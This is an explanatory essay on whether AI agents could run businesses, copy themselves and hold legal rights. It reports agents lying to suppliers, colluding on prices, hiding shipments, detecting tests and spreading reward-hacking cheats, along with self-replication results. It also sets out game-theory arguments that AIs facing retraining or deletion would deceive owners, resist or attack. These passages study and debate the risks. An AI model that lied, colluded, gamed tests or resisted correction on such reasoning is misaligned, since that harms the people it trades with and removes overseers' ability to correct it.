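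Barnett also thinks it is wrong to deny freedom to a sophisticated mind because of what it is made of. Parents accept that their children will develop their own values and may become powerful. Most people would be horrified if someone genetically engineered a child only to serve its parents, and Barnett sees little difference between that and demanding permanent obedience from an AI with a comparable mind. He accepts that AIs are less predictable than children and that this is a reason to extend their freedoms slowly.

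Barnett's moral argument depends on AIs having minds that matter morally, which he thinks advanced AIs probably will. If he is wrong, the result could be what Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing but has nobody left to enjoy the results.

Kulveit and colleagues believe that humans would lose something important even if their living standards never fell, because they could no longer direct the world's resources towards goals they chose. Barnett could answer that the aristocrats lost this power too, but the people who replaced them needed food, clean air and a tolerable climate as much as they did, while AIs may need none of these.

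After a peaceful transfer of power to AIs, the peace would also have to last. AIs might respect human property for a century because trade with humans was useful, then stop when it no longer was. By then, humans might not control any army, court or tax office they could use to resist.

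## What have AI agents done when given money, a business or the means to copy themselves?

The scenario requires AI agents to earn more than they cost to run and to spend the surplus on more copies of themselves. Since 2025, researchers have put agents in charge of simulated businesses, real shops, a café and a set of online companies, and have separately tested whether models can copy themselves. Most of the business trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that also runs a platform for AI-run companies, so it benefits from the attention the trials attract. Because people own all of these businesses, the trials can show whether an agent can make money, but little about what an AI that owned itself would do with it.

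### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee were each simple tasks, but it was hard to do them consistently over runs of more than 20 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a bigger memory might not have prevented them.

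Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It searches the internet for suppliers and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

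| Model | Average final balance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | Early 2026 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | Early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | By September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 |

The first three scores come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. According to Andon's trend line, the best score has risen by about $822 a month. Andon thinks a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. At $822 a month, the best model would need almost five more years to reach that amount, though the pace may change.

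Running the agent costs very little compared with what it earns. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports developer fees of $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol over a simulated year. In the growth rule's terms, Sol earned about $1,160 a month and cost about $9 a month to run. An AI that could do this repeatedly in a real market would multiply very fast.

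But the simulation supplies the customers. Sales depend on price, season, weekday and weather, and a machine with sensible stock and prices will make sales. The agent also moves cans from storage to the machine with a software command, so it doesn't have to hire anyone.

Some models also detect that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model than most of those in the table, came only twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon's findings. Fable recalled the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a set price elasticity, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trick. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and haggled weakly. Scores, whether low or high, may therefore partly reflect how a model behaves when it identifies the situation as a test.

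### Competing agents

Andon also runs an arena in which several agents operate machines at the same location. They can undercut, trade with and email one another, and each is scored on its own balance. In four games in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three had earned more when they ran a machine alone. Competition among just three machines lowered Sol's average by 27% and Grok's by 25%, and under the growth rule, a fall in earnings like this slows growth.

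All three models also lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda after its supplier had refused to sell it for $1.00. It told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. Sol kept goods it had never paid for. In its notes, Grok wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

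These results give mixed support to Hendrycks's argument that competition favours AIs that bend the rules. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score and never lied, while Opus 5.5 lied and earned less than Opus 5. Andon also tells the agents that it will judge them only on their final balance, which is a harsher instruction than most real managers get.

Price-fixing varied just as much. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. In other simulations, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which may partly explain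 why it formed more cartels.

AIs that collude could keep a surplus to reinvest long after competition would have removed it. The contrast between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can still change collusive behaviour from one model to the next.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025 a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic concluded in *Project Vend* that "we would not hire Claudius". According to the report on the second phase, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop had lost money and employees had talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point, Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

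Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) acknowledges that none of the agents running its own machines had made a meaningful profit either, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered customers credit towards its happy-hour prices, which amounted to borrowing from them on terrible terms.

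By December 2025 Claudius, the AI agent running a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, was making money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits newer models and better tools, but reports that legal problems and manipulation by humans continued. This is the best evidence so far that an AI agent can run a real shop at a profit. The market was an easy one, though, because the shop served employees of an AI company who wanted to see what the agent would do.

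Less friendly customers produced a very different result when an AI ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices, with a second AI as chief executive and a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters had manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A self-owning AI would deal with people like this every day, with no owner to refill its account.

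In April 2026 Andon opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Hanna Petersson of Andon says this happened because old orders drop out of the model's limited working memory.

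The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported that the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of food and drink by May and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, so it was too early to call the café a failure. Six months later, the café was doing worse. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running Mona equal or exceed the café's revenue, even before wages and ingredients are counted.

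Mona also has human help. A woman from Andon who lives nearby handles the cash register and the technical side, although Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the woman rarely comes by.

Andon's shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, also opened in April 2026. Its manager, an agent called Luna, received $100,000, according to the Komando.com podcast episode *World's first AI store manager*. Luna signed a lease, negotiated with suppliers and hired people. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). A reporter who visited in September found no customers.

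Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon. That seems a little harsh, since the failures are informative too. But the criticism is a good reason to be careful with the sales figures of any AI-run shop, because some customers come to see the AI, and a second café with the same gimmick would attract fewer of them.

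### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, removes most of the human help. Three of the strongest models each designed and started five real online businesses (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents could start other agents to help them. They could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026.

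| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, a total of $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra ranked first because it did almost nothing. It spent $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served, including an actor who plays Santa.

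Fable came closer to running a working business than its second place suggests. It sold $316 worth of energy-code reports to builders and $338 worth of same-day funeral programmes. Every sale in the test came through Google's advertising, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had reached 4% with the same adverts and prices, its revenue would have been about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710, a loss of only about $14 per business before the cost of compute.

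The trial lasted only three days, and few human founders make a profit that quickly. The sample was also small, with five businesses per model, launched just before Christmas. The test shows that today's best models can set up a business and get strangers to pay within days, but nobody has yet shown that they can do so at a profit, in an open market and without human help.

It also revealed a practical obstacle that involves legal personhood. Astra would not agree to a website's terms of service for the business it was running, and it asked humans for help 21 times. Fable would not enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form. Neon made one up twice and needed the least help of the three. Ordinary online services are designed for human users, so they block honest agents more than dishonest ones. A recognised legal identity would remove that obstacle for honest agents, and would also make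 it easier for them to operate alone.

### Paying for compute and making copies

The café's figures show that some agents are far from supporting themselves. To do that, an agent would need to cover the cost of its compute as well as its stock, rent and staff, month after month, from sales to people who want the product.

Some AI wealth comes instead from gifts and speculation on an AI's fame. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. An anonymous person then created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT, the bot promoted it, and at its peak the tokens had a total market value of more than $1 billion. People sent the bot tokens, which made it rich on paper. An AI can therefore attract a fortune, but a thousand copies of Truth Terminal could not each have become rich this way, so the growth rule doesn't apply to this case.

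Tests of self-copying do not measure whether agents can earn money. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's file, starting the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. Five models attempted 20 families of tasks in controlled environments. On 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It reached that level on nine families when only the hardest version of each was counted. The models could rent cloud computers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running.

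Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. These results predate the models of 2026, so they probably understate what current models can do.

In a 2024 study, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI agents could carry out the whole process of copying themselves, rather than testing the separate skills involved. A model from Meta started a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90%. Anyone can download both models, and the researchers supplied the computer, so the agents did not have to steal the model files or pay for computing.

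An AI with its own company could also skip some of the hardest steps in RepliBench. It could rent compute as an ordinary customer and run a model that is free to download, and a registered company can pass many identity checks that an anonymous program can't. In the third link, a lawful self-owning AI would probably find it harder to earn enough to rent compute than to copy itself.

### How cheating spreads among agents

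A large population of AIs may behave differently from one AI working alone. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the only way to pass was a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

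When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not fully stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

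Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid's agents picked up a bad habit within a few rounds, without any of them multiplying or any developer changing a model. That is much faster than natural selection, which took about eight years in the earlier example of fast and slow reinvestors. A market of AI-run companies might change as quickly as Vaid's agents did if the companies could see which tricks their rivals got away with.

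But the habit didn't always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Restarting agents often, with short notes and no record of past cheating, might therefore be an easy safeguard for a company's owner, but a self-owning AI would have to choose to do this to itself.

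The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But it invented price quotes to get cheaper soda in Andon's simulation, so an agent's honesty when programming may be a poor predictor of whether it will trade honestly.

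## Would giving AIs property and contract rights make humans safer?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, think that AIs most need legal rights when their goals differ from ours. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that an AI that owns nothing and expects its owner to replace it has nothing to lose by turning on people, but that it would have something to lose if it had property and customers. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them or their property. An AI with these rights would own itself, whereas humans would own the A-corp that Salib and Goldstein later proposed with Arbel.

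The argument concerns AIs of "moderate" power, roughly as capable as people. Humans could switch off a much weaker AI, and a much stronger one could defeat humans regardless of the law.

### The game without rights

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, which may retrain or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do this whenever an AI's goals differ from their own, since an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less to the company than a replacement that shares 80%. Retraining or deletion would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the government would take the company's side, which gives the AI a reason to treat people in general as opponents.

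Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs in which each side chooses once whether to attack the other or leave it alone. An "attack" is anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so for humans it includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
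| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AIs either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

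The threat of punishment doesn't help, because a fine wouldn't make things worse for an AI that already expects its owner to delete it.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order rests on the assumptions that a winner can use what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that striking first is better than defending. These assumptions are reasonable for two evenly matched sides, but they might not hold for AIs that humans monitor well. If AIs could expect to gain only 2,500 from a surprise attack, because humans would usually stop it in time, AIs that expected humans to leave them alone would have no reason to attack. Better security could therefore reduce AIs' incentive to attack, which is part of what Salib and Goldstein want rights to do.

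Treating each side as one player is also a simplification. Salib and Goldstein defend it for AIs, arguing that copies with the same goals might act together. Humans are more divided. For example, a company that deletes an AI gets all the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate.

### Why a right not to be harmed isn't enough

People who worry that AIs might suffer often propose a right not to be deleted or retrained without good reason. Such a right would protect an AI from the worst treatment, but its owner could still make it work all day for the owner's goals. Salib and Goldstein test whether the right would also prevent conflict between AIs and humans.

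With the original numbers, a law that makes humans treat AIs a little better could keep the peace. If AIs got 1,500 for obeying and humans got 3,500, AIs would prefer obeying to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans would prefer this arrangement to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But this peace depends on humans continuing to exploit AIs. If people became kinder and left AIs alone, AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

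A small change in the numbers also makes the right useless. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but humans who exploit obedient AIs have only 3,999 to share with them. AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone, so no division of the 3,999 satisfies both.

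AIs would also have good reason to doubt the promise. Everything the right gives to AIs comes out of humans' share, so humans would always be tempted to take it back. They would be even more tempted if they expected AIs to grow stronger, because a war would be easier to win now than later. An AI that expected humans to break the promise would face the same incentives as in the original game.

### How trade changes the payoffs

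Humans and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear the case. Courts can enforce smaller deals. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI designs a vaccine in return for compute it can use for any purpose. Under current law, the buyer could take the vaccine and refuse to provide the compute, or the AI's owner could confiscate it.

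In their model, a deal that both sides honour is worth 3 to each. Without enforceable contracts, a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing, so neither side deals and each gets 1. With enforceable contracts, a court makes the cheat pay damages and costs, which leaves it with only 2, so both sides keep their word.

Each side gains only 3 from a deal, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking. AIs then have a reason to believe that humans will respect their rights, because humans benefit from doing so.

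Giving AIs these rights doesn't guarantee peace. If either side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each chase a hare instead if they doubt the others. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans could take everything a weak AI produced, so giving up some of it would be a convincing sign of good faith.

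Supporters of giving AIs these rights cite evidence from human conflicts that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade have had less violence between the two groups. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from groups whose members could not copy themselves or stop needing one another within a few years.

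### How much future trade is worth

The figure of 1,667 deals counts a deal in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth

3 + 3(1 − *d*) + 3(1 − *d*)² + … = 3/*d*

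This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. At any higher rate, trade is worth less than attacking, however long it continues. The discount could reflect impatience, or the chance after each deal that trade will end, for instance because the law changes or AIs stop needing what people sell.

The table shows the recalculated payoff when both sides trade. The last column shows how confident each side must be that the other will trade before trading becomes its better choice.

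| Discount per deal | Value of trade to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 3,000 | No level is enough |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | More than 50% |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | More than 17% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | More than 4% |

At a discount of 0.10% per deal, trade is worth the same as leaving each other alone was in the original game, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. With one deal a day, the 0.06% limit is about 20% a year, so trade could remain the better choice despite a lot of doubt about the future. With one deal a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year, and a slight doubt would make attacking more attractive. The size of the gains matters just as much as the frequency of deals. If each deal were worth 0.3 instead of 3, the discount would have to stay below 0.006%.

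The model also understates what an AI could gain by trading first and attacking later, because an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it had already earned from trade. A real AI could trade for years, keep its earnings and then attack. So a long history of peaceful trade would not in itself protect anybody, and an AI would hold back only to preserve future trade.

### Barnett's case for freedom

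In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post that draws on Salib and Goldstein's paper, Matthew Barnett expects the first AIs with goals of their own to be too weak to take over the world. Their owners could retrain them at any time, so these AIs might try to escape or ask for legal freedom. But asking reveals that an AI's goals differ from its owner's and may get it retrained, so the AI does better to pretend to share its owner's goals. Barnett foresees an arms race in which humans monitor increasingly capable AIs that have a strong incentive to deceive them. AIs with legal freedom could instead be open about their goals and pay for what they wanted.

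Barnett's example is an AI about as capable as a person that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals them, people may shut it down, and then it won't make any more. If it can own property, it can buy a factory and make paperclips openly. He accepts that this wouldn't work for an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he thinks such goals would be rare.

He also presents rights as a precaution. If AIs turn out to share people's goals, they can give their income to people, and humans will have lost very little. He would still keep some controls on AIs and wouldn't grant every right they asked for.

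Giving AIs property and contract rights is meant to protect humans if AIs have different goals, but that is also when humans would lose the most by granting those rights. Such AIs would keep their income and spend it on their own goals, and humans could lose a large share of the economy as a result. That might still be much better than a war.

### What would AIs still want from people?

Trade protects humans only while they have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein accept this and say their argument would fail if human work became worthless to AIs. They think comparative advantage could delay this for a long time, perhaps indefinitely.

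In one thought experiment, an AI wants to discover prime numbers and is better than people at everything. If chips are scarce, it might still pay people to maintain its servers so that it can spend its chip time on primes. A smarter AI would give up even more primes by doing the maintenance itself, so it could have more reason to hire people.

Whether these rights would make humans safer depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy limits what an AI can do, keeping people alive uses up the resource it needs most. Salib and Goldstein write that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would build fusion reactors and end the shortage. Chips currently cost more than energy, which is better for humans, but an electricity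 shortage could change this.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trade with humans has some value to AIs. Trade would keep the peace only if it were worth more to AIs than seizing what humans own. In the earlier example, a person who answered phone calls saved an AI 30 cents' worth of chip time an hour. If that person owned a field, a ruthless AI might value the field much more than the phone calls. AIs could also trade with one another, so if they got rid of humans, they would lose only what no other AI could supply.

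Another reason Salib and Goldstein expect peace is that war destroys resources. They describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%.

The terms get worse for humans as AIs get stronger. If AIs had a 90% chance of winning the same war, they could expect 72% of the total from fighting, and humans 8%. Both sides would still gain from peace, but AIs would insist on at least 72%, and humans might have to settle for little more than 8%. That deal would avoid a war but would not prevent the loss of control that the scenario describes.

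Humans could improve their position by making war more damaging for AIs. An emergency off-switch would help even if it worked only some of the time. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were losing. Losing the chips would probably hurt AIs much more than people. But the system would have to survive an attack and never go off by accident.

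### Getting rich within the law

AIs with property rights could also gain power without breaking any rules. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights they propose could eventually let AIs gather the resources they need to disempower humanity, which they call "a serious concern".

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would make things worse only if a moderately powerful AI used its wealth to become so strong that it had no reason to fear a war and nothing to gain from trade. It would then attack, and humans would have lost their earlier chance to beat it. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than an attack by AIs without rights. In their model, moderately powerful AIs without rights attack as soon as they can, so at worst rights would delay the war.

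That reply depends on the model's starting assumption. If companies can keep AIs under control without granting them rights, there is no war to delay, and rights would create rich competitors for little benefit. But if control is going to fail, delaying war could be very valuable. People therefore often disagree about AI rights because they disagree about how well control will work.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights. AIs would have no right to improve themselves, no general right to privacy and no right to reproduce, because their numbers could otherwise soon exceed the human population many times over. They are undecided about political rights. They would also attach duties to the rights that AIs did receive:

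- not to increase their own abilities without human oversight;
- not to buy weapons or political influence;
- to record what they use compute for and report it to regulators;
- to give regulators copies of their model files.

The penalty for breaking these rules would depend on how much the violation helped an AI become ungovernable, even if it hadn't yet harmed anyone. An AI with property could pay such a penalty, which is one of Salib and Goldstein's main reasons for thinking rights must come before duties.

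Proposing these limits concedes a lot to people who fear the scenario. The scenario's third link depends on AIs spending their earnings on more copies of themselves, and Salib and Goldstein agree that unlimited copying could undo the benefits of trade. But withholding a right to copy doesn't ban copying. An AI that could rent compute could run more copies of itself unless a law forbade this and somebody enforced it.

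The duties also don't restrict ordinary investment. AIs could obey all of them, keep reinvesting and eventually own half the world's wealth, as in the earlier example of fast and slow savers. Salib and Goldstein are trying to prevent a violent catastrophe, and their model doesn't count a peaceful economy owned mostly by AIs as a failure. They expect that people could become immensely wealthy by trading with AIs.

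But their own reasoning suggests that the peace might not last. They point out that even if human work had no value, AIs could have a reason to trade with people just to buy their resources, but "only until the resources were reallocated". AIs that had bought most of the land and power stations would have almost reached that point. As people ran out of resources to sell, their safety would depend more on the value of their work.

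Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AIs rights would be irreversible. If an AI attempted a takeover and failed, they expect people to unite and withdraw AIs' rights, which would have existed only to keep humans safe. This seems likely after a violent attack. But if AIs bought land gradually, no single purchase would alarm people as much, and by the end many people might depend on AIs for their income.

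### Could developers remove the wish for property instead?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to Barnett's post by comparing its proposal to stopping burglars by giving them the money. Byrnes argues that whatever the law forbids, an AI that would gain by doing it will look for a way. AIs that can't own property will look for ways to get it anyway, and AIs that can own property but can't steal, evade taxes or release pandemics will look for ways to do those things. If developers can make AIs that truly don't want to steal or start pandemics, they should also be able to make AIs that don't want property, so property rights don't solve the problem in either case.

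Barnett replies that it matters what the law lets AIs do. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with money, and very few goals require theft. If AIs can get most of what they want legally, the extra gain from crime may not be worth the risk. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war because they fail to reach a bargain, not just because their values differ.

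Byrnes answers that the paperclip AI would make more paperclips if it could own property, and more still if it could also start pandemics. In his example, an AI would double its wealth by releasing a pandemic that killed the people it worked with, but it would have a 40% chance of getting caught. If getting caught meant losing everything, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. An AI that cared only about expected wealth would therefore release the pandemic, and the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 50% to deter it. The peaceful bargain would be for humans to pay the AI not to do it. Byrnes calls that extortion, and the AI could demand more soon afterward.

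They also disagree about why people obey rules. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has an inborn wish to look good to the people they respect, so a society can cope with the 1% or so who don't care about its norms. He doubts it could cope with 99%, especially if they included judges, police officers and tax inspectors. Barnett thinks people mostly learn these norms, and that the norms survive because cheating usually doesn't benefit the cheater. When it does, people start cheating, as students did with ChatGPT.

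Vaid's experiments give some support to both Barnett and Byrnes. Most agents copied cheats that seemed to work, as Barnett would expect, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, which fits Byrnes's view that an AI's own motives matter a great deal. Since that model still lied in Andon's simulation, training seems to produce honesty in only some situations. This leaves a gap in Byrnes's argument, because if developers can make AIs only partly law-abiding, a legal way to earn money could reduce the temptation to break the law. It wouldn't end the mistrust that Barnett worries about, because humans would still have to watch for theft and more serious crimes.

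Barnett expects that in the long run humans will matter so little that AIs will have no reason to harm them. He compares humans to today's hunter-gatherers, who don't get in the way of most people's plans. The comparison is worrying because farmers and governments took most hunter-gatherers' land. Barnett admits that people harm wild animals in a similar way, often without meaning to, but he gives three reasons why humans might do better: they can negotiate and make agreements, AIs might protect weaker minds because they expect stronger AIs to overtake them one day, and people might use technology to improve their own abilities. These reasons would be little comfort to someone who had already lost their property, though Barnett would accept a world in which humans could count on a comfortable retirement.

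### Switching off an AI that has rights

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Harari and others fear that rights would stop people from shutting down a dangerous AI. Even Salib and Goldstein's short list of rights could do this, since it lets AIs sue people who deliberately harm them. In October 2026 Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon responded to this fear in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They discuss an AI that the law recognises as a natural person with a right to continued existence, which is a harder case than an AI-run company. They don't recommend building such an AI, and they don't think today's models qualify.

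Their answer depends on the difference between deleting an AI and suspending it. If its keepers save the model's file and current state, a suspended AI can later continue from where it stopped. Suspension therefore takes away its liberty but not its existence. Governments are often allowed to restrict people's liberty to protect the public if they follow a fair procedure, for example through quarantine, pre-trial detention and the commitment of dangerous psychiatric patients.

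American courts use a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure is fair. They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and whether more safeguards would prevent it, and what the government needs. A suspended AI loses time, but it doesn't suffer or age, and the government can undo a mistake by switching it back on. If many lives are at risk, the test would probably allow officials to suspend the AI first and hold a hearing afterwards.

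Alexander and Simon sketch a system in which a trusted monitoring AI, which would not itself be a legal person, would suspend an AI that showed predefined signs of danger. A board of humans and AIs would then review the case. The suspended AI couldn't speak for itself, so a representative it had chosen beforehand would argue for it. The AI could appeal, and at regular reviews the government might have to justify keeping it switched off. Without such reviews, a suspension could become permanent, which would amount to deletion. Permanent deletion as a punishment would require a criminal trial and the same standards as the death penalty.

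They also think this guarantee would make AIs less likely to resist, because an AI that expects to wake up again loses less by being switched off. Salib and Goldstein's doubts about a bare right not to be harmed apply here too, since AIs would have to believe the promise. But keeping this promise would cost much less, because storing a file is far cheaper than letting an AI run. Anthropic has already promised to keep the files of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The guarantee might still mean little to the paperclip AI, because it can't make paperclips in storage.

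A law could also give AIs property rights but weaker protection against suspension. *Debatable AI Persons*, a blog post, calls this mixture "patchy rights", meaning full rights in some areas and none in others. Officials could then pause an AI in many situations where they couldn't detain a person, as long as they followed an official process.

The legal argument is persuasive, though no court has considered such a case, and Alexander and Simon stress that their proposal is speculative. Carrying out a suspension could be much harder than justifying it. An AI with money could rent computers in several countries, and switching off one copy would leave the others running. Alexander and Simon think an AI would need a lasting identity to count as a natural person, and that this might be easiest to establish for a robot whose whole mind runs on its own hardware and can't be backed up. The self-owning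 AIs in the scenario are more like the opposite, with many copies running on rented computers. If each of ten thousand copies had a right to its own hearing, the board could take years to hear them all. If one hearing covered every copy, somebody would first have to prove they were the same AI.

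## Would refusing AIs personhood prevent the scenario?

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Such a law would stop an AI from owning property in its own name, but not from running a company that owns the property. It would also have almost no effect on how well AIs compete with people for work.

### The state laws

Scholars call these laws nonpersonhood statutes. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) found that legislators in twelve states had introduced such bills since 2022, and that four had become law. In November 2026, Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four states with such laws.

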